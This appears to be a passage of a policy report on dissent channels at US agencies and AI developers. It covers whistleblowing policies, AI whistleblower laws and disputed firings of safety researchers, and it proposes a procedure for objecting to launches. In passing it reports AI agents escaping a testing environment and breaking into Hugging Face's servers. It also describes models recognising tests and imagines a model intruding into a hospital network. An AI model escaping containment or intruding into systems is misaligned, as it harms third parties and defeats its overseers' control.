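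The drug review center at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) combines the two approaches. A reviewer who thinks a drug's risks outweigh its benefits takes the objection up the management chain, as at NASA. If it reaches the center's director, a panel examines it and the director decides. An urgent case can go straight to a panel if the center's ombudsman, who manages that stage, agrees. The reviewer can appeal to the wider FDA only on the grounds that the center did not follow its procedure, not that it was wrong about the drug.

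The center created this procedure in 2004 and revised it in 2010, after a congressional investigation found that political appointees had ignored career officials' objections to a policy that blocked some lawsuits over allegedly unsafe drugs. Staff have hardly used the panel stage since. The ombudsman received two submissions in the nine years before POGO's 2020 study and rejected both for not meeting the criteria. The center had more than 5,000 employees, many of whom weigh uncertain evidence in their work, so a lack of serious disagreement probably does not explain the low number. Managers may have settled disputes earlier, but the ombudsman does not automatically hear about those cases, so the center had no count of them.

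### The NRC's faster process in 2026

The NRC's procedure has changed a great deal since POGO's study. The ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law meant to speed up nuclear licensing, required the agency to make each differing opinion's effect on its schedules "commensurate with the safety significance" of that opinion. In May 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a broad reform of the agency in Executive Order 14300. That June, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that promotes advanced reactors, held a workshop for former commissioners, senior leaders and staff. The alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) lists the dissent procedures among its four main subjects.

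On March 6, 2026, the NRC cut its target for deciding a Differing Professional Opinion from 135 working days to between 11 and 21, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Its target for a non-concurrence is now 11 to 15 working days; these cases had historically taken 59. A new screening tool ranks disputes by their importance for safety, and the agency devotes more effort to the higher-ranked ones. It also checks whether it has already dealt with the same issue.

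Mike King, the executive director for operations, said that many of these disputes "are not all that safety significant" and that the agency did not want to spend years on them. Some of the time saved should not disadvantage dissenters, because it comes from having employees assigned to a case work only on that case instead of fitting it around their normal duties. A faster ruling also helps a dissenter who is right, since the disputed position stays in force until someone changes it.

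Other reductions in time are harder to explain unless the review is less thorough. Under the 2023 rules, the panel alone had 75 working days to write its report, more than three times what the agency now allows for the whole case. King said the changes would not affect thoroughness. He cited two trials that the agency finished in an average of 7.5 working days, but both were non-concurrences, which never needed a panel. Their speed is also little evidence that the answers were good.

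Another problem with the screening tool is that the dispute is often about how much an issue matters for safety. The engineer who objects to less frequent pump tests thinks the tests matter a great deal, and the managers who approved the change presumably do not. If the ranking relies on the agency's existing view of the risk, the cases where that view is wrong may get the least attention. The NRC could reduce this danger by letting someone outside the responsible office do the ranking, or by letting the dissenter contest it.

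King said that staff used the two procedures about ten times a year or fewer, out of thousands of decisions. From 2010 to 2018, the average for the two together was about 18 a year. The agency has shrunk since then, but probably not by enough to explain the whole drop. Staff may be settling more disputes informally, or they may see less point in objecting.

The NRC is also rewriting much of its rulebook under the executive order, including its radiation exposure limits, so its staff have more decisions than usual to disagree with. In September 2026, two senior Democrats on the congressional appropriations committees asked the agency for every non-concurrence and differing opinion about that work, along with management's responses. This request should be easier to meet than Michael McCaul's demand for the Kabul cable, because the NRC already has a procedure for releasing such files and can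 remove the authors' names.

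## 2024 to 2026: how AI developers handle internal disagreement

In May 2024, reporters revealed that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize it. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice within a week, but the episode showed other staff what critics might face. On June 4, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that AI developers know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have only weak obligations to tell anyone, and that confidentiality agreements stopped employees from telling the public.

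Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name.

### What the Right to Warn letter asked for

The signers asked AI developers to make four commitments:

- not to make or enforce agreements that bar criticism about risks, or punish critics by withholding equity they have earned
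- to give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization
- to support open criticism, including in public, as long as critics protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

The two commitments on criticism protect disagreement, such as a researcher writing that a launch was reckless without revealing anything secret. The commitment on confidential information covers disclosure, and the signers accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed. Employees could use that process both to pass on test results and simply to argue that managers had misread them.

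William Saunders, one of the signers, defined a risk-related concern in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* as an argument that a system "is causing now or could cause harm in the future." This definition doesn't require anyone to have broken a rule.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published on the day of the letter, criticized the signers for accusing their companies of recklessness while giving few details. The criticism was fair, although a fuller account might have breached the agreements they were protesting.

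The letter would have given AI employees more audiences for their concerns than a State Department dissenter has, but none of its four commitments requires a company to reply to a concern, let alone decide whether it is correct.

### Does a disagreement count as a concern?

Suppose a researcher at an AI developer tests whether new models will break into outside computer systems on their own. She thinks the latest model needs another month of testing. The company has followed its own testing rules and concluded in its risk report that the danger is low, and the executives who have read her objection still want to launch next week.

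At OpenAI, her objection would count. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated January 12, separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns," which include any good-faith concern that the company's technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society. The examples include "gaps in alignment, red-teaming, or launch processes." (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.)

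OpenAI later changed the text of its October 2024 policy, which described AI safety concerns as violations of laws, regulations or company policies (OpenAI, 2024). Yet when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, surveyed companies for its *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI answered that its policy covered credible safety concerns that might violate no specific policy. An employee who had read only the 2024 version could easily have concluded otherwise.

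Under the 2026 policy, employees who dislike a decision should also consider whether it was well intended, soundly reasoned and properly debated. If it was, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." A limit like this is reasonable, because a company cannot reopen every launch that somebody opposed. But our researcher might accept that her managers debated the launch in good faith and still think they made a dangerous mistake. The policy lets her escalate, though a cautious employee might read the passage as advice not to.

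Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides its routes differently. Its voluntary commitments page lists an emergency system for incidents of harmful use, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework it uses to manage dangerous capabilities. Only the forum clearly fits our researcher's objection. She could use the anonymous channel to argue that a risk finding based on too little testing breaches the framework, but that would probably fail if her colleagues could reasonably defend the finding.

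Anthropic has since published its policy for the anonymous channel. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, notes that the policy explicitly covers only breaches of the framework, and that other, unpublished policies cover other misconduct. According to AIWI, outside research partners and evaluators also seem able to use the channel. In the 2025 survey, Anthropic and OpenAI both said they covered safety concerns about conduct that broke no policy. Outsiders could not check Anthropic's answer because its whistleblowing policy was not public at the time.

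Google DeepMind gave the same answer. Its staff are subject to Google's public code of conduct and several internal policies. The code tells employees to speak up about anything they think isn't right, but its reporting procedure is mainly for suspected breaches of the code. Whether it covers concerns about a lawful launch decision therefore depends on the internal policies, which outsiders can't read.

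Meta publishes the least on this question. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison, *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency*, found a reference to a whistleblowing policy in Meta's code of conduct, a reporting line and a complete harassment policy. None of these clearly covers our researcher's objection, and Meta's answers do not appear in the later survey. In the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), Meta averaged 2.2, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored between 4.7 and 4.9. Those three also lost many points, and scores on individual items went as high as 10. Anthropic scored zero on the accessibility of its policy, before it published its whistleblowing policy on its scaling framework.

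Anthropic has a different practice that comes closer to formal dissent on a "low risk" finding. In October 2025 it published a report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work or that of others, which it judged very low but not completely negligible. Alongside the report, it published a review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for flaws in the company's safety arguments, and another by METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Both reviewers agreed with the overall conclusion but had reservations about the argument. Outsiders could read an internal critic's objections next to the finding, which is almost never possible at the State Department. But the company asked for these criticisms, so our researcher would benefit only if the reviewers happened to share her view or she persuaded them to include it.

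### Who replies, and who is protected

At OpenAI, our researcher would normally raise her concern in meetings about the launch. She could also take it to the Compliance team at any time, either directly or through the team's Integrity Line. Compliance would then consult experts and try to determine whether the right people had made the decision with enough information. If it thought they had, it could take no further action. Otherwise, it could send her concern to senior leaders, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI stresses that this process is not a formal investigation.

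This makes it a reporting mechanism like the Dissent Channel, but with an extra filter. The State Department must pass a valid dissent message to the Secretary, while OpenAI's Compliance team decides whether senior leaders hear about a concern. That may be unavoidable if staff raise many concerns. But a team trained to detect misconduct has to rely on the company's own experts to judge a technical dispute, and those experts may have helped make the decision being challenged.

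OpenAI's promise of a reply is also weaker. It aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and send an update within 30 days. It tells people who raise safety concerns when the review has ended, but its policy sets no deadline for doing so and does not require it to give reasons. In the 2025 survey, Google DeepMind reported firmer deadlines: an acknowledgement within seven days, an update within 30 and an outcome within 90. It also reported that people have a right to go to leaders or outside bodies if it misses those deadlines.

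The companies offer more anonymity than the State Department, where a dissent message carries its author's name. OpenAI's Integrity Line lets Compliance exchange messages with reporters without knowing who they are, and Anthropic's anonymous channel uses NAVEX, an outside company's reporting system. In the survey, Google DeepMind also reported technical measures to protect anonymous reporters. In a small technical team, as in a small embassy, readers may still be able to tell who wrote a message from its argument.

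All of them forbid retaliation in some form. OpenAI's definition includes isolating a person or reducing their responsibilities, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management." The State Department specifically bars supervisors from marking someone down for a dissent message. OpenAI's policy has no equivalent rule, so a manager could still mark our researcher down as a poor collaborator.

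AIWI warns that an internal policy usually creates no enforceable right, because most American technology workers are employed at will, so their employer can dismiss them without giving a good reason. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* made a similar criticism of OpenAI's earlier policy. AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues which found that internal whistleblowers bring over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people raise concerns internally first, so this figure does not show that doing so is riskier than going outside. Three-quarters of the people who received awards from the US securities regulator's whistleblower program in 2021 had first tried to raise the matter internally.

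Some AI employees expect the same quiet penalties that diplomats describe. AIWI's *AI Companies* quotes one respondent to an anonymous AIWI survey who anticipated "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination." AIWI found that many insiders did not know or understand their company's procedures, but it does not say how many it interviewed. When AIWI compared the companies, no major AI developer published how many concerns it received or what became of them, so no one could tell whether such fears were justified.

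### Why protect a warning when no rule was broken?

The argument for protecting warnings about lawful conduct is that AI developers have few safety rules to break. Reporting breaches works well in an industry where regulators have already decided what is dangerous. A nuclear engineer, for example, can usually point to a required test that somebody skipped. AI developers mostly choose their own tests and limits on acceptable risk, so a company can follow every rule and still release a system that its staff have good reason to fear. The Right to Warn signers made this argument in 2024, when there were even fewer rules.

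American law already protects some warnings by federal employees about lawful decisions. Teresa Chambers's warnings about public safety could be protected even though the budget she criticized was lawful. The Whistleblower Protection Act, which covered her, does not cover employees of private companies.

Companies have reasonable objections to a right to disclose "danger". Nearly any product could harm someone, so an employee who lost any internal argument could leak the matter and claim protection. An employee may see only part of the evidence and be wrong. Disclosures could also reveal how to build or steal a powerful model. In its January 2026 statement on the revised policy, OpenAI cited national security as a reason to keep banning the release of trade secrets, except where employees have a legal right to make protected disclosures.

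Lawmakers can address much of this by restricting who receives the warning and setting a threshold for how serious the danger must be. A regulator can receive technical evidence without publishing it, and a high threshold excludes ordinary disputes. But the higher the threshold, the fewer honest disagreements the law protects. Our researcher might think the chance of disaster is one in a hundred when her employer thinks it is one in ten thousand. That difference matters a great deal if she is right, but she would struggle to present it as proof of a specific danger.

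### What the law covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents at developers of the largest models. Our researcher would qualify because she tests for such incidents, but a colleague who builds the product and notices the same problem might not.

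She may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, her superiors or certain colleagues with the power to investigate. She needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The danger need not involve a violation, so the law protects some warnings about lawful decisions.

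A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also fall into a listed category, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control. An objection that a launch might lead to thousands of small frauds would not qualify.

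The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. An employee who thinks an honest colleague misjudged the evidence and wrongly found the risk low therefore has no violation to report. She would have to show reasonable cause to believe that the danger itself was specific and substantial.

Large developers must also provide a reasonable internal process for anonymous disclosures by covered staff. The company must give the discloser monthly updates on the investigation and any action it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the discloser accuses of wrongdoing. These requirements fill two gaps in OpenAI's own procedure by guaranteeing covered staff updates and ensuring that the board learns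 of their warnings. They do not require an independent party to decide who is right.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive mainly protects people who report lawbreaking, and the EU's AI Act extends it to breaches of the Act. Employers must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. According to OpenAI's policy, which summarizes the directive, an employee may go public only if a proper report brought no appropriate action in time, if the danger to the public is imminent or manifest, or if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

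EU law may still cover more disagreements over judgment than it seems to. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so our researcher could argue that inadequate testing is itself a breach. She would need reasonable grounds to believe this, and a good-faith dispute over one more month of testing might not meet that standard. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models (2025) comes closer to addressing policy dissent. Its signs of a healthy risk culture include letting staff challenge decisions about serious risks and surveying them anonymously on whether they feel able to raise concerns. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta declined.

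The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further than SB 53. It would protect employees and contractors whether or not they work on safety. They could report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let foreigners steal AI technology, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. A worker who suffered reprisal could complain to the Labor Department and later sue, and an employment contract could not waive these rights. Under this bill our researcher would not have to show that 50 people might be hurt, but she would still have to persuade a court that she had warned of a danger and not just objected to a schedule.

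### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, which relied on a report in The Information. Aschenbrenner had worked on the team responsible for controlling future AI systems smarter than people. Silicon UK noted that OpenAI fired the two after an internal investigation and that it was unclear what they had supposedly leaked.

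Aschenbrenner gave his side in a podcast interview that June. He said that in 2023 he had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its models or research secrets. He first shared it with colleagues and leaders, and after a serious security incident he sent it to some board members. The personnel department gave him a warning for going to the board. When the company later dismissed him, he said, it told him that the memo was a major reason he was being fired rather than warned again.

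Leopold Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a planning document on safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said he had removed anything sensitive and that such sharing was normal at the time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cautioned in *OpenAI #8* that these were the details "at least according to Leopold."

OpenAI told the *New York Times* in July 2024 that his concerns had not led to his departure. It also disputed his description of its security.

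Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI could have dismissed him for sharing the document and also been glad to lose a critic, or it could have used the document as a pretext. The dismissal letter, the earlier warning and the document would help an independent investigator decide.

The memo was policy dissent, because how much to spend on stopping foreign spies is a matter of judgment and Aschenbrenner did not accuse anyone of breaking a security rule. Like Archer Blood's staff in Dhaka, he put his objection in writing and sent it to people with the power to act. Two months after his dismissal, the Right to Warn signers requested a right to approach the board. That right would have covered sending the memo, but not obviously sharing the planning document with outside researchers. The proposed federal act would offer some protection for reporting a security lapse, but not for seeking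 outside comments on a company document.

### Pacing the Frontier

On July 28, 2026, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. It had 1,134 signers on its first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and more than 1,200 by the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). At least 394 people at OpenAI eventually signed.

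The letter was collective, public dissent, similar in size to the 2017 message against the travel ban. The diplomats sent that message through a confidential channel, but it became public at once. The AI employees did not seek confidentiality because they were addressing a government and competing companies, which no single company's internal procedure could reach. A developer that slows down alone may fall behind, so a researcher who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast gains little by persuading only her own managers.

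The open letter was also unusually safe to sign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among the signers. OpenAI, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, agreed that the world might at some point need to pace AI development and offered to help with the necessary tools. Two years earlier, the current OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter had done so anonymously. The difference may reflect a better climate for dissent, or only that employers agreed with the request. The signers did not ask any company to delay a particular model, which would have tested their employers' tolerance much more.

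Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had also worked at OpenAI, was far blunter when he resigned that September. He accused both companies of racing toward AI that could improve itself and "gambling with our lives." Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Like the diplomats who left over Iraq and Gaza, Coxon gained the freedom to speak plainly by giving up his job.

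### The three OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. METR published its report in late August. Around the start of October OpenAI dismissed both of them, along with Jasmine Wang, who managed safety programs.

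OpenAI accused the three researchers of mishandling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said its work required "a high degree of trust." The company denied that the firings were about "safety concerns or speaking out." It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations, but did not describe them (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It also called its investigation "thorough" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026).

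Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account on October 8 in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking a story to The Information about models that would be harder to monitor. They pointed out that the story had damaged their own work on keeping models' reasoning readable to humans.

Each of them described a different dispute with the company. Korbak said that his job was to communicate with METR, and that OpenAI told him, orally but not in writing, that the problem was how he did it. Wang said OpenAI's reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had permission to use it for recruiting, and that the IT department failed to remove her access when she later asked it to. She also said that she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working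 with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. He said he had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and he believed the company fired the three of them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

An investigator could settle much of this dispute. IT records should show whether Wang asked to lose her access, and the documents should show what Balesni removed. It would be harder to decide whether Korbak broke the rules, because the three say OpenAI was still writing its policies for such investigations while he was working on one. Even if all three made mistakes, someone would have to judge whether dismissal was proportionate and whether the company would have treated less outspoken staff the same way. OpenAI's October 9 statement did not include the findings of its own investigation.

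OpenAI's concern-raising policy would probably not have protected the three. It lists improper system access, mishandling restricted data and unauthorized disclosure to third parties as misconduct. It guarantees a right to contact government authorities, but METR is a private nonprofit. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to an outside evaluator either. Korbak and Balesni say they got into trouble over their communication with outsiders, and the public accounts do not suggest that the three lost their jobs for filing a concern with Compliance. The policy does not explain how staff may work with outside evaluators.

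Korbak and colleagues feared that the dismissals had made their former coworkers afraid to speak. If conduct that was normal one month was grounds for dismissal the next, they wrote, everyone at OpenAI would be "left guessing where the line is." They asked the company to explain how staff may work with outside safety organizations and to keep its promise to let independent evaluators work inside it. They offered no survey or count of people who had fallen silent, and dismissed employees have an interest in how others see their dismissal. But the fear does not depend on their being right about OpenAI's motives, because a researcher who cannot tell whether the group was dismissed for carelessness or for dissent has reason to be more careful about both.

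## How a dissent channel at an AI developer could work

The idea of copying the Dissent Channel is at least twenty years old. In *Internal Separation of Powers* (2006), the law professor Neal Katyal argued that Congress had largely stopped checking the president after the September 11 attacks, so the executive branch needed checks of its own. He found it "troubling" that other agencies had nothing like the channel and thought copying it was "necessary" for the civil service to work as well as the Foreign Service. He also suggested that employees might send dissents to an official outside their agency.

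His evidence was weaker than his argument. He overlooked the NRC, which had been ruling on dissents for 26 years. In a shorter version of the essay, *Toward Internal Separation of Powers* (2006), he wrote that people who use the channel "are often promoted." The longer version cites the 22 mid-level officers who won the Rivkin Award between 1968 and 1992, all of whom later reached the Senior Foreign Service. But the award is older than the channel, so its winners' careers can't show what happens to people who use the channel.

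POGO made its case in 2020 by pointing to crises that employees might have helped prevent. In 2009, outside reviewers found frightened staff at the New York Fed and advised it to create a formal channel for "turning systemic concerns into recommendations for action." Four years later, only a third of Federal Reserve employees thought it was safe to speak up and challenge things. In 2019, two members of Congress tried and failed to create a dissent channel for the military and the Defense Department's civilians.

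POGO recommended that every government agency with a dissent channel open it to contractors, allow anonymity and have an office that is independent enough of the agency's leaders assess each dissent first. It also recommended that someone else hear appeals and that the agency publish yearly figures on use, outcomes and claims of retaliation. Most of these recommendations would suit a company too.

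The closest published plan for AI is also for a government body. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, imagines that the US government has taken over the development of AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. She wants the project to have a resolution mechanism, because the most important dissents would probably be technical. Contractors could use the mechanism, which is modeled mainly on the NRC's procedure, including its surrogates and appeals.

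In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) ask AI developers to record every consequential decision, who made it, whether anyone challenged it beforehand, and whether the decision-maker accepted, overrode or ignored the challenge. They don't propose a dissent channel as such. They studied fifty older safeguards, from football referees to trading halts on stock exchanges, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. That should encourage a company thinking of going first, although the study covered only safeguards that survived, so it doesn't show how many single rules never became lasting safeguards.

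None of these is a design for a dissent channel at a private AI developer. The design choices and example below are this report's analysis, not any company's plan.

### What the channel covers and who may use it

A dissent channel would probably work better if it covered any decision that feeds into a safety finding, rather than only formal safety findings and decisions to release a model. The narrower scope would give reviewers a document to examine and a date to work to. But a release follows a long series of smaller decisions, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. Staff who can object only at the end will often object too late for anyone to redo the work.

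An engineer might think the company should not sell to armies, or should not be building such powerful models at all. A panel of three colleagues can't settle that, any more than an investigator could have settled the argument between Blood and Farland. The company could use panels to resolve technical disputes and, for disputes about what it ought to be doing, guarantee that its chief executive and board will read the objection and answer it.

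Reports of fraud and lawbreaking would go to the compliance team, as they do now. The company should accept objections even to decisions that managers made in good faith after a proper debate. OpenAI asks its staff to consider whether managers decided this way before they escalate, but using that as a test for the channel would exclude objections to honest mistakes, which are the main reason to have one.

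The State Department doesn't let contractors use its channel. At an AI developer, the same rule could exclude some of the people who try to make models fail before release. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, a legislative proposal, would protect even unpaid advisers and interns. A contractor may know only part of a project, but reviewers can supply the missing facts.

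A dissent message should need only one author. The Syria and travel ban messages leaked while employees were collecting names or soon afterward. Reviewers could instead ask the author's colleagues privately whether they agree, so that leaders learn how widely staff share the objection without anyone passing the text around.

### Who receives an objection

Compliance teams are a convenient choice to receive objections because they already run the hotlines. Transformer described the drawback of OpenAI's earlier arrangement, which sent concerns through the legal team that would also have to respond on the company's behalf. Sending objections straight to the chief executive gets attention, but may put the person who most wants a launch in charge of handling a complaint about it.

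Another possible recipient is an internal audit team, which checks how a company manages its risks and reports to the board. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, recommends that AI developers set one up. He concedes that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it works only if its staff can recognize bad practice. Auditors would need to borrow technical reviewers from elsewhere in the company, but they could choose the reviewers, enforce the deadlines, and make sure the chief executive and a board member each get a copy of the dissent on the first day.

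Reviewers can question a named author quickly and judge what she was in a position to know. A fully anonymous author is safer but can't easily help write a statement of agreed facts. A surrogate can do that for her, though every exchange takes longer. Even then, the company's computer logs may show who had opened the test results. The author should be able to choose among these three options. Rosenbacke and colleagues would keep challengers' names out of any public summary but name the person who overrode them, which is fair because that person had the power to decide.

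### Deadlines, answers and launches

The State Department's 30 to 60 working days to reply equal six to twelve weeks. If an AI developer released four models every seven weeks, it could release six or seven more during a twelve-week wait for an answer to an objection. Not every release brings new dangers, and perhaps few companies keep up such a pace, but a reply that takes months is still of little use to someone who objects to a launch.

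The Nuclear Innovation Alliance advised the NRC to keep scaling its response to the safety significance of each dispute. A company could similarly give reviewers hours for an alleged emergency, two or three weeks for a dispute about a coming launch, and longer for everything else. In a week, reviewers can check a calculation or read a sample of test results, but they can't run a major new experiment.

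A panel of independent reviewers should investigate, but a named executive should decide. If the panel's view were binding, it would be hard to say afterwards who was responsible for a launch. Because the executive usually wants to launch, the company could borrow the Energy Department's rule that an official who departs from a panel's advice needs approval from someone more senior.

An AI developer would have to decide whether a launch should wait while a dissent is pending. At the State Department, the policy goes ahead in the meantime. In Toyota's factories, by contrast, any worker who suspects a problem can pull a cord that stops the production line. Hastings-Woodhouse wants something similar for her government project. Any member of the technical staff could immediately halt the training of a model, but extending the halt would require approval from increasingly senior people. She recognizes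 that a saboteur could abuse this power, and offers a weaker alternative in which staff could request a pause and a review team would have to consider the request quickly.

The best default for a company is probably NASA's rule, under which a manager can proceed but must accept responsibility for the risk. Steps that nobody can undo should be an exception. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but not one that people have already downloaded, so releasing a model for download should wait for the ruling.

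### Appeal, protection and publicity

An appeal takes time, and many directors know less about AI than the reviewers do. The FDA's drug center limits the final appeal to whether the center followed its own procedure. But the NRC's fuel dispute led to changes only after an appeal. A board committee could rule within two or three days if it had the reviewers' report and only had to decide whether the executive's reasons for rejecting the report made sense.

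The company would have to provide most of the protection itself. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, California's main whistleblower statute covers employees who report a breach of law inside their company, so it doesn't protect someone who thinks a lawful launch is unwise. The company should write its promise of protection into employment contracts. It should also bar managers from giving people lower performance ratings for the arguments that led up to an objection, which the State Department's rule on evaluations does not protect.

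The board should see every objection, with the reviewers' report and the answer, but outsiders could see less. Karl Koch, the founder of AIWI, told Transformer that he wanted companies to publish how often staff use internal channels and what comes of it. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge. A company has good reason to withhold details that would help rivals or attackers, but it can still publish the totals.

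### A "low risk" finding three weeks before launch

Suppose a company plans to release a model on March 23, 2027. In its risk report, the company rates the risk that the model will break into outside computer systems as low, because the model never tried to in 200 test runs. A researcher reads the records and discovers that in 60 of those runs the model wrote that it was probably in a test. Hastings-Woodhouse notes evidence that models can learn to tell testing from real use, so those 60 runs may reveal little about how this model would behave after release. The researcher wants to repeat 50 runs in a more realistic setting, which would take a week. The head of testing thinks the other 140 runs are enough. The researcher files an objection on March 2.

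Suppose first that the company has copied the State Department's rules. The chief executive's policy staff can reject her message if they think senior people have already heard her view in full. Otherwise, they must immediately send copies to the company's top officials and acknowledge the message by March 4. A substantive reply to her is due between April 13 and May 25, three to nine weeks after the launch. The people who wrote the risk report may help write the reply, and she can't appeal.

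Even this procedure has some value, because the chief executive receives the objection three weeks before the launch and could order the extra runs with one email. But no rule requires any decision before March 23, and the researcher may still be waiting for a reply from the chief executive if the model breaks into a hospital's network in early April.

Now suppose that the company has a short clock and requires a signed acceptance of risk.

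| Date (2027) | State Department's rules | Short clock and signed acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| March 2 | Researcher files; top officials get copies | Researcher files; chief executive and a board member get copies |
| March 4 | Acknowledgement due | Both sides sign a statement of agreed facts |
| March 5 | | Internal audit picks three reviewers, one from her list |
| March 12 | | Reviewers report |
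| March 16 | | Responsible executive answers in writing |
| March 18 | | Last day to appeal to the board committee |
| March 22 | | Committee rules |
| March 23 | Launch | Launch, unless someone has postponed it |
| April 13 to May 25 | Substantive reply due | |

In a short agreed statement, both sides accept that in 60 of the 200 runs the model mentioned being tested. They disagree about whether its silence in the other 140 means it hadn't noticed. The reviewers read a sample of the records, and two of the three recommend the extra runs.

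The executive in charge of the launch can either order more runs, which would delay the release by a few days, or sign a statement accepting the risk. The statement would have to explain why the 140 runs are enough, what the company will watch for after the launch and what would make it withdraw the model. Because signing would go against the reviewers' advice, a more senior executive must sign too. Neither executive could later claim not to have known about the risk, and the researcher would have a written commitment to hold the company to.

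She may be wrong. If the model behaves the same way in the new runs, the company will have a better-supported finding after a delay of a few days. If the executives sign and nothing bad happens, that won't prove they were right, because unlikely harms usually don't happen. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge the decision by whether the company disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered the warning in writing.

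This timetable is ambitious. It gives the executive ten working days to decide, slightly less than even the NRC's new target, and the NRC has not yet shown that it can review a difficult case well at that speed. Managers could also defeat the timetable by finishing the risk report on March 19, leaving her one working day to read it before the launch. The company would therefore also have to give staff any safety finding at least 15 working days before a launch that depends on it. An employee who withholds evidence until the last minute should still get a ruling, but the launch should not normally have to wait for it.

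### How often staff might use it

Over the long run, the State Department has averaged about nine dissent messages a year from some 25,000 employees. At that rate, a company of 3,000 would get about one a year.

From 2010 to 2018, the NRC received about 18 formal objections a year from 3,000 to 4,000 employees. At that rate, the same company would get 14 to 18 a year. Most would be objections to drafts, and two or three would be Differing Professional Opinions. At the FDA drug center's rate, the company would get one objection every seven or eight years.

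The highest of these estimates is more than a hundred times the lowest. The differences probably reflect what each procedure covers and requires more than how often people disagree. An AI developer that accepts objections to drafts should expect a number closer to the NRC's, at least if its staff trust the procedure.

None of these rates show how many objections would be worth hearing, or whether a low number means that staff are content or afraid. Surveys help only a little. The NRC (2014) was encouraged that only 15 percent of its employees said they would be unwilling to file a Differing Professional Opinion, but employees had filed just 28 since 2004. A single controversial launch could also prompt a year's worth of objections in a week, which an average would hide.

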